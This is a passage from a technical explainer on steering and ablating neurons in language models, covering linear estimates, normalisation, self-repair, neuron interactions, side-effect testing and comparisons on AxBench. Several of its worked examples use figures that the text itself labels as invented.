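It is odd that a correction is needed, because for a tiny addition the slope equals the gradient by definition, including its sign. The correction would make sense if the shifts had moved each activation away from zero, so that a neuron at −4 went to −5 instead of −3. But the paper describes plain additions, so anyone using NeurGrad should check the direction on a few neurons first.

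The estimates also became less accurate as the groups grew. Zhao and colleagues changed the activations of up to 4,096 random neurons at once, each in the direction that should favor the correct answer, and compared the sum of the estimates with the actual change. The correlation stayed at 0.7 or above when they changed each activation by up to 0.5. With changes of up to 2, the correlation was lower for Llama 2 7B, but still above 0.5 for the largest group.

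### Curvature and normalisation

The straight line fails when the gradient itself changes along the way. A better approximation for one neuron is

Δm ≈ g·Δa + ½h·Δa²,

where h is the rate at which the gradient changes. Suppose g is 0.5 and h is −0.1. Raising the activation by 1 adds 0.45 to m, close to the straight-line estimate of 0.5. Raising it by 5 adds 1.25, half the estimate, and raising it by 10 adds nothing at all. One source of curvature is the gates of later neurons, which open or shut as the residual stream changes.

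The conversion from logits to probabilities is itself nonlinear, so an effect can be linear in logits but nonlinear in probabilities. If two tokens start out equally likely and are the only real candidates, raising one token's logit by 1, 2 or 3 raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95, respectively. A researcher who predicts the size of an effect should therefore say whether the prediction is about logits or probabilities.

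Normalisation causes a different problem. The hand-worked Dallas example kept the normalisation factor ρ fixed, but ρ grows with the length of the residual stream, and some neurons work almost entirely by changing it. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models. The neurons' output vectors are unusually long but point in directions that hardly affect the logits. When active, these neurons therefore lengthen the stream, which raises ρ and shrinks every logit by the same proportion.

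In the Dallas example, the logits were 12.0 for "Austin" and 10.6 for "Texas". If an entropy neuron raises ρ from 1 to 1.25, they fall to 9.6 and about 8.5. "Austin" is still the top answer, but the model's confidence in it is lower, because it is now 3.1 times as probable as "Texas" instead of 4.1 times.

To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues set six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average activations, once with ρ free to change and once with ρ held at its original value. Holding ρ fixed removed most of the effect for some of the six, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. Multiplying an entropy neuron's output vector by the token vectors would make the neuron appear to do nothing. RelP should also miss the neuron's effect, because it treats the normalisation factors as constants.

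Normalisation also limits what extra strength can achieve. Each block rescales the residual stream before using it, so what matters is how much of the stream points in the new direction. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and a researcher adds c copies of a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the stream has these two parts:

| Strength c | Part in the new direction | Part in the original direction |
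|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

Raising the steering strength from 20 to 100 adds little in the new direction but removes most of what the residual stream still contained about the text. This is probably one reason strong steering makes writing less fluent. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* (2026) likewise finds that steering methods differ mainly in how they combine turning the stream with changing its length.

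### Self-repair

When a researcher removes part of a network, later parts often make up for some of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. They also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of the most likely next token. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

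Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the drop in the right token's logit with the drop in the head's direct contribution to it:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect.

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Part of this compensation comes from components that oppose the head even in the unaltered model. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

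Normalisation contributes too. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which reduces the normalisation factor from ρ to ρ′ and raises the remaining logits:

Δlogit = (ρ/ρ′ − 1)·logit + (ρ/ρ′)·Δdirect.

With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct loss of 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide.

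Researchers found self-repair too noisy to predict from a simple rule. It varied widely from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the removed head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. The neurons responsible also differed between tokens. In a study of one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the effect of altering neurons follows a simple rule. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then altered these neurons by different doses. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron's activation unchanged,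 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the value from the other statement.

For each later unit, they measured how much it contributed to the right verdict at each dose. The result was close to a straight line:

contribution = b + γ·dose.

If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, meaning that it contributes less to the right verdict when the core signal is strong and more when the signal is weak. One such neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the preference for the right verdict by 2.1 in the unaltered model and raised it by 3.9 at the most extreme dose. Of the 81 later units, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights.

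The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was within 9% of each unit's range. The responses levelled off beyond −1. The researchers could also use the stored weights to roughly predict how steep each line would be, based on how closely the core neuron's output vector matched the later unit's input, but not whether the slope would be positive or negative.

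The two studies may both be right. Ahmad and colleagues averaged over hundreds of statement pairs in a single question format, whereas Rushing and Nanda reported noise between individual tokens of ordinary text. An average can follow a line even when single cases scatter widely around it. The newer study also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because swapping one activation for another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a component does.

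Self-repair, in which later neurons compensate for a change to earlier ones, does not make the gradient estimate wrong if the later neurons respond linearly, because the gradient already includes their response. But it causes errors when researchers count only a neuron's direct contribution, and it makes the effects of large changes hard to predict once the later neurons' responses level off.

Dose also shows why switching a neuron off can be drastic. If the neuron whose activation always lies between 4 and 6 is at 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, the midpoint is 5 and one unit of dose is one unit of activation. Setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) on the true statement is a dose of −5, which is on the same side of the midpoint as a full swap but five times as far away. On the false statement it is a dose of +5, which makes the usual signal for "false" five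 times as strong. Zero ablation would therefore push both answers towards "false", when the researcher only meant to remove the neuron's information.

### Two neurons with the same job

Redundancy can hide a neuron's importance. In this invented example, neurons A and B each add 3 to the input of a later neuron, which adds its input to the logit of "Paris", up to a maximum of 3.2. The rest of the model gives "Paris" a logit of 10 and "Lyon" a logit of 11. Removing either A or B lowers the "Paris" logit only from 13.2 to 13, but removing both lowers it to 10, below "Lyon".

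| Switched off | Input to the later neuron | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Lyon" | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 13.2 | 11 | "Paris", by 9.0 times |
| A | 3 | 13.0 | 11 | "Paris", by 7.4 times |
| B | 3 | 13.0 | 11 | "Paris", by 7.4 times |
| A and B | 0 | 10.0 | 11 | "Lyon", by 2.7 times |

Together, the two ablations lower the logit by 3.2. Each alone lowers it by 0.2, so adding their separate effects predicts a drop of only 0.4. The gradient predicts no drop, because the later neuron is already past its maximum. The six "an" neurons that Shilov and colleagues found behave similarly.

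The difference between the joint effect and the sum is the interaction:

interaction = effect of both − effect of A − effect of B.

Here the interaction is −3.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −2.8. An interaction can also be positive. If the later neuron multiplied its two inputs, and each input were 2, it would produce 4. Switching off A, B or both would remove all 4. The separate effects would therefore add up to 8, twice the loss from switching off both.

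Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that interactions between components affect activation patching in general, even when a researcher patches only one component. Part of the measured effect depends on the state of the other components. This part grows with the distance between the original and patched activations, and it is negligible where the model is nearly linear between them. The interactions can involve pairs of components or larger sets, so testing pairs doesn't rule out an interaction among three.

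Ahmad and colleagues measured interactions in models with two core neurons by altering the neurons separately and together. In Mistral 7B at low doses, altering both neurons moved the counterweights by more than the sum of the two separate effects. In Gemma 2 9B, fully swapping both neurons moved the counterweights by an average of 0.43, slightly less than the sum of the single swaps (0.34 and 0.13). The interaction may therefore strengthen the joint effect in one model and weaken it in another, even on the same task.

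### Distributed Sparse Interventions

One way to handle interactions is to choose the units and their strengths together, as *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) does with a method called DSI. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one number in an attention head's output at the last token, before the model adds that output to the residual stream, rather than an MLP neuron. Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 of these units, and DSI typically alters 64 or fewer.

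The aim is to make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't explain. Given only "Ecuador", for example, the model should answer "Quito". The method starts with 100 prompts that each include ten solved examples and 100 that include none. For each unit, the researchers subtract the average activation without examples from the average with them, and call the difference a′. They multiply a′ by the gradient of the right answer's logit, calculated with rules much like RelP's, and keep the n units with the highest products.

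An optimiser then gives each unit its own strength s, and the alteration adds s·a′ to the unit's activation. At each step, the optimiser recalculates the gradients with the current alteration in place, adjusts the strengths to make the right answer more probable, and may replace some units with others. It takes up to 50 steps and starts from ten different points.

Ernst and colleagues use a small example to show why recalculating gradients helps. Suppose the output is the product of two numbers, both equal to x. One alteration adds δ₁ to x before it splits into the two numbers, and another adds δ₂ to just one of them afterwards. The separate effects are 2xδ₁ + δ₁² and xδ₂, and the joint effect is their sum plus δ₁δ₂. If x, δ₁ and δ₂ are all 1, the output rises from 1 to 6, an increase of 5. Using gradients taken once at the start, the predicted increase is 3. If the researcher makes the second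 alteration and then recalculates the gradient for the first, the prediction improves to 4.

The experiments covered 12 tasks and three models. Six "abstractive" tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as a capital city or a French translation. Six "extractive" tasks require choosing a word from the prompt, such as the one fruit among two animals. The comparison method kept the 64 units with the highest initial scores and multiplied all their differences by one common strength, which the researchers also tuned. These are the average accuracies on new prompts without examples:

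| Model and task type | Unaltered | 64 units, common strength | 64 units, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 8B, abstractive | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B, extractive | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B, extractive | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

On Llama's abstractive tasks, the refined alteration also beat a steering vector at its best layer, which scored 0.57. But refining changed which units were in the group as well as their strengths, and many of the final units weren't among the 64 with the highest initial scores. The rise from 0.66 to 0.89 therefore reflects both changes, and the strengths alone may account for only part of it. Refining improved larger groups less. With 3,072 units in Llama, it raised the score from 0.84 to 0.90.

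For English-to-French translation in Llama, Ernst and colleagues sampled units from the 16 with the highest initial scores and altered them one at a time. Some lowered the right answer's logit, although the estimate had ranked them among the most helpful. The logit also rose and fell nonlinearly as the strength changed. When they altered pairs of units in different layers, they got the best result by giving the two units different strengths.

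They then applied the method to AxBench, a benchmark for steering open-ended writing towards a described concept, using 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models. For a closer study, they took 150 concepts that the 9-billion-parameter model could be steered towards reasonably well, with 256 units for each. They measured the overlap between each pair of concepts as the number of shared units divided by the total number of distinct units in the two groups. Grouping the concepts by this measure gave 26 clusters, with 15 concepts left over. Many clusters make sense, such as one containing personal struggles, loss and distressing situations and another containing scientific measurements and protocols. The largest, however, mixes punctuation, real estate, past-tense verbs and hadron physics.

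If two concepts share many units, steering towards one could plausibly affect the other, although overlap alone doesn't show that it will. Eighty-one units appeared in over 80% of the 150 groups, so a typical group contained at least 65 of them. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these units help to express concepts of any kind. But some may instead reflect the difference between two models' writing styles, because GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained each concept and Gemma wrote the comparison texts.

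### One vector with four effects

The straight-line estimate covers only the size of an effect, but changing the strength can also change which task the model is steered towards. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards separate tasks when used alone but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

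Contrary to two common assumptions, these results show that adding more of a direction to a model's activations does not always produce more of the same concept, and adding two directions does not always combine their concepts. Gates can cause such exceptions because a weak push may open one set of later gates, while a stronger push opens others that cancel the first set's effect and produce something else.

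One objection is that the vectors are unnatural. Hewitt trained them to have these effects, and a vector of several thousand numbers gives training a lot of freedom. A direction that the model already uses for a concept might behave much more simply. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good reason to call other steering vectors more natural. An average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also strange, and trained vectors steer better and damage the writing less. Anyone who relies on the distinction would need to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these examples, which Hewitt accepts may be possible.

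The reply refutes the claim that directions always behave linearly. It doesn't show how often an ordinary steering vector's effect changes with strength, because the experiments were designed to find vectors whose effect does change. Hewitt agrees that some directions may really be linear.

Scaling a neuron also steers along a fixed direction, its output vector w. A sudden change of content is less likely than with Hewitt's vectors, because w comes from the model's original training and nobody chose it to have four effects. It is still possible, because the later layers contain the same kinds of gates. The risk is greater for methods such as DSI, which train the strengths of many units to produce one result. A label that a researcher confirms at a factor of 2 could be wrong at a factor of 5, and two groups that work well separately need to be tested together before anyone combines them.

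### Calibrating an alteration

Choosing a strength takes a few extra runs on held-out prompts. A good starting point is the neurons' normal range of activations on such prompts. Ahmad and colleagues found that the effect is more likely to change linearly with strength inside that range.

The researcher measures a small change, extends the straight line, and writes down the predicted effect of each larger change before testing it. Quality needs measuring at every strength too. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) warns that steering vectors often make models considerably worse and that many studies don't check properly. It recommends measuring perplexity on well-written text and accuracy on small versions of standard benchmarks. For the group that promotes exclamation marks in emails, the results might look like this, with invented figures:

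| Scaling factor | Predicted change in the logit of "!" | Measured change | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 10.0 |
| 0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 10.1 |
| −1 | −4.0 | −2.1 | 10.6 |
| −2 | −6.0 | −2.3 | 13.0 |

The line is accurate down to a factor of about 0.5. If the researcher decided beforehand to accept at most a 2% rise in perplexity, the strongest acceptable factor is 0. A factor of −1 would lower the logit by another 0.6 but raise perplexity by 6%, and −2 would do much more damage for almost no further effect. If a factor of 0.5 already removes enough exclamation marks, it is the better choice. The researcher should also read some longer outputs at each strength, since small faults on each token can add up over a page, and what replaces the exclamation marks may change with strength.

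To test for interactions, the researcher alters each pair of neurons together and compares the result with the sum of the two separate effects. This is manageable for a group of 20, which has 190 pairs, but a group of 64 has 2,016. For a large group, it takes fewer tests to alter the whole group at once and compare the result with the sum of the single effects. If they differ a lot, the researcher can split the group in half, test each half in the same way, and continue with whichever half shows the larger gap. If neither half shows a large gap, the interaction is probably between neurons in different halves, and a different split may reveal it.

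The final test needs prompts that weren't used to choose the strength. This matters more when every neuron has its own strength, because there are more numbers to fit. In their AxBench experiments, Ernst and colleagues used five instructions to set the strength and five others to score the result, which is a small number for either purpose. If the chosen strength fails on the new prompts, the researcher needs another unused set to test a different strength.

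## Side effects, and how other methods compare

Perplexity and a few small benchmarks are enough for choosing how strongly to alter the neurons, but an alteration can pass both and still change behaviour unintentionally. A broader set of tests can catch these side effects, and it also lets researchers compare neuron steering with other methods. If a prompt, a fine-tuned model and a steering vector all produce the target behaviour, the best choice is usually the one that changes the model's other behaviour least.

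### What to measure besides the target

| What to measure | Typical test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Accuracy on exam questions, mathematics and code | Changes in tone or wording, and losses that gains elsewhere cancel out |
| Fluency | Perplexity on human-written text, or a judge's rating of the model's own writing | For perplexity, loops and drift in long replies; for a judge, fluent falsehoods |
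| Instruction following | Whether a reply does what the prompt asks | Wrong facts in a reply of the right form |
| Related behaviours | Tests of behaviours that resemble the target | Connections that nobody thought of |
| Inputs where nothing should change | KL divergence, or a count of changed answers | Anything outside the sample |

An alteration can change many of a model's answers without changing its average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 exam questions correctly, and an alteration makes 60 of those answers wrong but corrects 60 that were wrong before. Accuracy is still 80%, although the results have changed on 12% of the questions. Counting the newly wrong and newly correct answers separately takes no extra runs.

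Perplexity has a similar weakness with rare tokens. If the probability of one token in every 1,000 falls from 0.5 to 0.0005 and nothing else changes, the average loss rises by ln(1000)/1000, or about 0.007. A perplexity of 10 would rise to only 10.07, well within the 2% limit in the email example. If the rare token were the factorial sign, the model could lose the ability to write factorials and still meet that limit.

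Tests on requests that an alteration should not affect can also miss rare side effects. If the alteration changes the replies to 1% of ordinary requests, a random sample of 300 will contain no affected request about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A researcher who sees no changes in 300 prompts can rule out rates much above 1%, but a service with a million requests a day could still give up to 10,000 altered replies. Even that limit holds only if the sample resembles the requests people send.

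If one method removes 95% of unwanted exclamation marks and alters 6% of other replies, while another removes 80% and alters 1%, neither is clearly better. Researchers should adjust the strengths until both methods remove the same share of exclamation marks, then compare how many other replies each alters. Alternatively, they can test each method at several strengths and plot the share of exclamation marks removed against the share of other replies altered.

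### Neurons that serve two behaviours

Some side effects arise because two behaviours depend on the same neurons. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They trained each model on ordinary conversations, then trained it further to prefer harmless replies. Their training method could only multiply MLP activations by learned factors, so the safety training scaled neurons without changing their output vectors.

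They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions on the same text, and kept the top 20,000, which is 3% to 6% of each model's neurons. As the earlier version wrote replies, they replaced those neurons' activations with the safety-trained version's before each new token. This restored over 90% of the safety-trained version's performance. Copying activations for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect.

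The 90% figure depends on how the effect is calculated. A separate model scored each reply, with lower scores for safer replies. On the main test, patching lowered Gemma's score from −8.2 to −12.6, while the safety-trained version scored −13.6. Patching therefore achieved 4.4 of the 5.4 points of improvement, or 81%. Dividing the patched score by the safety-trained score gives 93%, but that ratio depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. As a share of the improvement, the effect was 97% for Mistral and slightly over 100% for Llama 2. On HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, the share was between 71% and 82%. The effect is large and carries over to new requests, but a forecast of 90% would have been too high for HarmBench.

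The patching barely changed perplexity, the usual measure of damage, which rose by at most 0.1 on Wikipedia articles in the versions trained on conversations. But Chen and colleagues found that many of the neurons that matter most for safety also matter most for helpfulness. Giving these shared neurons their helpful activations made the models less safe, and giving them their safe activations made the models less helpful. The neurons for reasoning were largely separate from the safety neurons. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles was unlikely to reveal the conflict between safety and helpfulness, because predicting an article doesn't test how helpful a model is.

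Suppose the most helpful reply to a borderline medical question requires a shared neuron to have an activation of 1, while the safest reply requires 4. A single scaling factor can produce either value or a compromise between them, but not both at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that such conflicts explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training.

This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that promotes words such as "however" would have one clear output, but careful medical answers and polite refusals might both use it. Reading a neuron's output may therefore not reveal a conflict. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the top safety neurons' output vectors by the model's token vectors, the highest-scoring tokens were unrelated to safety.

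### The H-Neurons study

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons connected with hallucination, the habit of stating plausible falsehoods, and then checked what else those neurons affected. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 to which it always gave a wrong answer rather than "I don't know". They then measured the length of each neuron's contribution, relative to its layer's whole output, on the words that stated the answer.

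They trained a linear classifier to recognise false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons left with positive weights "H-Neurons", and these made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each model. In Gemma 3 27B, the H-Neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the same number of random neurons. But on questions about things that don't exist, the H-Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B reached only 43.1%, below the 50.6% of random neurons.

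A classifier like this picks out neurons that accompany hallucination, and they needn't cause it. Gao and colleagues therefore multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They had a specific hypothesis about scope, namely that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a readiness to go along with the user even at the expense of the truth. If so, turning them up should also affect four other behaviours:

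- accepting a question's false premise, such as a request for details about a cat's feathers
- believing false information in the prompt
- dropping a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right"
- complying with harmful requests

All four generally rose and fell with the factor. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If those are percentage points of compliance per unit of the factor, compliance rose over the whole range by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The prediction was right about direction and partly right about scope, which is impressive for neurons selected using only trivia questions.

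The curves were less regular than the averages. In some models, compliance with false premises or harmful requests dipped at intermediate factors. In Gemma 3 4B, the tendency to give in to a doubtful user rose and then declined. Gao and colleagues show mathematically that a neuron's share of its layer's output grows roughly linearly with the factor, but later layers can respond nonlinearly. Their method of selecting neurons may add to the irregularity, because it ignores the sign of a neuron's activation.

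A fall in all four compliance rates isn't necessarily an improvement. A model that rejected every premise, ignored all supplied information, never changed its answer and refused every request would get perfect scores on these tests. The problem is clearest in the test with false information. An assistant summarising a company's new price list should follow the document even where it conflicts with prices the model learned in training, and suppressing the H-Neurons might make it less likely to do so. Each of the four tests needs a counterpart in which compliance is right, such as questions with true premises or users who correct a real mistake.

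Accuracy on the original trivia questions is a weak check for side effects, because Gao and colleagues used it to choose the neurons. They set the penalty to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's trivia score with the H-Neurons suppressed, so they were unlikely to select a group whose suppression badly damaged that score. They conclude that suppressing or amplifying the neurons alone isn't enough for effective control, since the model also has to stay helpful.

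*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines the claim more closely. The neurons again predicted false answers, and suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did, across 500 test questions and five random seeds. But other neurons carried much of the same signal, and no neuron was selected on all three question sets. The penalty helps explain this. If two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one, and small chance differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

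Finding no side effects from altering one group of neurons doesn't show that altering another will have none, even if the same procedure selected both. Two groups selected using different questions may reduce hallucination equally well but differ in their other effects, so a researcher who repeats the selection also has to repeat the side-effect tests.

### AxBench

Most studies of steering use their own tasks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on the same task, working a given concept into replies to unrelated requests. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the request is for a recipe, a good reply is a usable recipe that mentions the bridge. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of existing learned features. Methods that needed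 training data got 144 examples per concept.

A language model acted as judge and gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
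| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

If any score is zero, the harmonic mean is zero, because the reciprocal of a score grows without limit as the score approaches zero. If the fluency score could fall gradually while the other two stayed at 2, a fluency of 0.1 would give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 10), or about 0.27, and a fluency of 0.01 would give about 0.03. An ordinary average would rate gibberish that mentioned the bridge and addressed the request above a mediocre but readable reply, while the harmonic mean rates the readable reply much higher.

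For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five requests, kept the best one and scored it on five others. These are some of the average scores:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Average of all settings tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | not tested | 0.676 |
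| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one vector to detect and steer) | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Learned feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

Full fine-tuning covered only the smaller model and 20 concepts, so its average isn't strictly comparable. Prompting scored highest even though it had no steering strength to tune, and its lead grew with model size. A low average mostly reflects failures, which score zero. Learned features averaged 0.165, which would mean that about five replies in six failed if every successful reply scored 1.

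Stronger steering lowered the instruction score with every method. In the later layers, the concept score mostly kept rising with strength, but in the earlier layers it rose and then fell, presumably because the text was becoming incoherent. ReFT-r1 gave the best concept score at any given instruction score. These results only partly support Hewitt's argument that trained vectors steer better than averages do. ReFT-r1, a trained vector, scored more than twice as high as the difference between averages, but the other trained vector came last.

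AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept, measured as the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear classifier reached 0.940, among the best results, but its direction was one of the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick better learned features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Learned features and classifier directions therefore show a gap very similar to the one between what a neuron responds to and what it adds.

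The benchmark rewards a method for putting the concept into every reply, so it doesn't measure whether the method leaves unrelated text alone, which is the main advantage that gating might give a neuron. It tests adding a concept but not removing one, and a reply full of false statements about the bridge could still earn full marks. The task also suits prompting unusually well, because the prompt can ask for exactly what the judge scores.

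### Learned features before and after AxBench

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) reported side effects from steering with learned features before AxBench. The researchers turned features related to social bias up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model kept most of its general ability within a moderate range of strengths but deteriorated beyond it. Even moderate steering had effects that the features' labels didn't suggest. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias also changed the model's answers on a test of age bias. A feature related to neutrality was more useful because it reduced several kinds of bias at once.

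Removing features worked much better in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to rely heavily on gender. The researchers traced its decisions to learned features, judged by hand which of those had nothing to do with the job, and switched them off. The classifier then relied far more on profession when tested on biographies with a balanced mix of men and women, and the correction required no such balanced data.

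The edit could be blunt because the classifier only had to recognise professions, which it could do just as well without information about gender. The same edit in a general assistant might cause it to use the wrong pronouns or give worse answers about a patient's medical history.

Learned features may have scored low on AxBench more because of how researchers chose them than because of the features themselves. Their labels came from an automatic system that, according to Wu and colleagues, often describes single tokens and misses more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and relabelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. This is a large improvement, since LoRA scored nearly four times as high as learned features in the original results. Prompting still scored well above LoRA in those results,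 and supervised selection loses part of the appeal of learned features, which was that they needed no labelled examples.

Choosing the right feature is difficult even when the labels look sensible. Researchers at Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they multiplied it by a negative factor. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all looked related to blue, judging by the tokens they promoted. But one of the three was not specific to blue, either in the texts that activated it or in its effects on later parts of the model. The researchers picked these groups because they were confusing, so the examples don't give a general failure rate. In these groups, though, a researcher who took the first plausible match would often have steered with a feature that didn't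 change the answer.

### Steering with a neuron's output vector

AxBench predates the revival of interest in neurons and didn't include them in its comparison. Ernst and colleagues have since matched recent steering methods on AxBench by altering larger groups of attention units. For MLP neurons, the most relevant comparison is Shone and Dunlap's second post, from November 2026. They used neurons' output vectors as steering vectors in open-weight models and found that these steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

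A trained vector or classifier needs labelled examples, and a learned feature needs a dictionary trained for that particular model. Shone and Dunlap's result is notable because they needed neither. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search could choose the neurons.

Neurons may have done so much better here than learned features did in AxBench because they were chosen partly by their J-lens readouts. Wu and colleagues chose features by labels that mostly describe when a feature is active, and the sapphire example shows how easily such a choice can go wrong. Someone who also checks what a neuron adds can discard candidates that only respond to the concept. The two studies used different tasks, though, so a direct comparison between neurons and carefully chosen features could still favor either.

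The neurons did less well as detectors. They generally recognised harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labels therefore seem to help more with detection than with steering, which again fits the AxBench finding that a method good at one is not always good at the other.

Using a neuron's output vector in this way bypasses its gate, so it affects text as broadly as any other steering vector. The result therefore supports the claim that neurons push in useful directions. To test whether they also confine a change to the relevant text, researchers would need to compare adding the output vector with scaling the neuron, with both adjusted to have the same effect on the target.

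### Choosing a method

Prompting should usually come first because it had the best average score in AxBench, takes minutes to try and leaves a record that anyone can read. In the email case, an instruction to avoid exclamation marks at the end of sentences might solve the problem without affecting "5!" or "!=", since the model can distinguish an email from a calculation. A prompt still needs the same side-effect tests as any other method, because an instruction about punctuation can also make the writing stiffer. Prompts are a poor choice where users have a reason to bypass them, or where the behaviour is hard to put into words.

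Fine-tuning is better when the change should be permanent and there are good examples of it. It scored well ahead of most steering methods in AxBench, and the finished model runs without special code. Its faults tend to come from the examples, as with the biographies in which all the nurses were women. There is also no simple way to describe what it has changed inside the model.

A trained steering vector suits a change the researcher wants to adjust or turn off between requests. If only a few dozen examples are available, the easiest vector to try is the difference between two averages, though ReFT-r1's scores suggest that training the vector is worth the extra work. A learned feature makes sense where a good dictionary already exists for the model, especially if the aim is to remove one identifiable cue from a narrow task.

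Altering neurons is most useful when a researcher has access to the model's internals but has no labelled examples and no dictionary. It also helps show which parts of the model produce a behaviour, whereas a prompt can change the behaviour without revealing anything about those parts. If the aim is just to fix the emails, altering the neuron group is worthwhile only if the model then does better on the factorials and the code than it does with a prompt that reduces exclamation marks by the same amount.

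## What a successful intervention shows about causes

Suppose a researcher switches off a group of neurons and the model stops naming capital cities. Calling these "the capital neurons" would combine four claims that one experiment rarely supports together: the group is enough to produce the behaviour, the behaviour depends on the group, the group affects nothing else, and the model has no other way to produce the behaviour.

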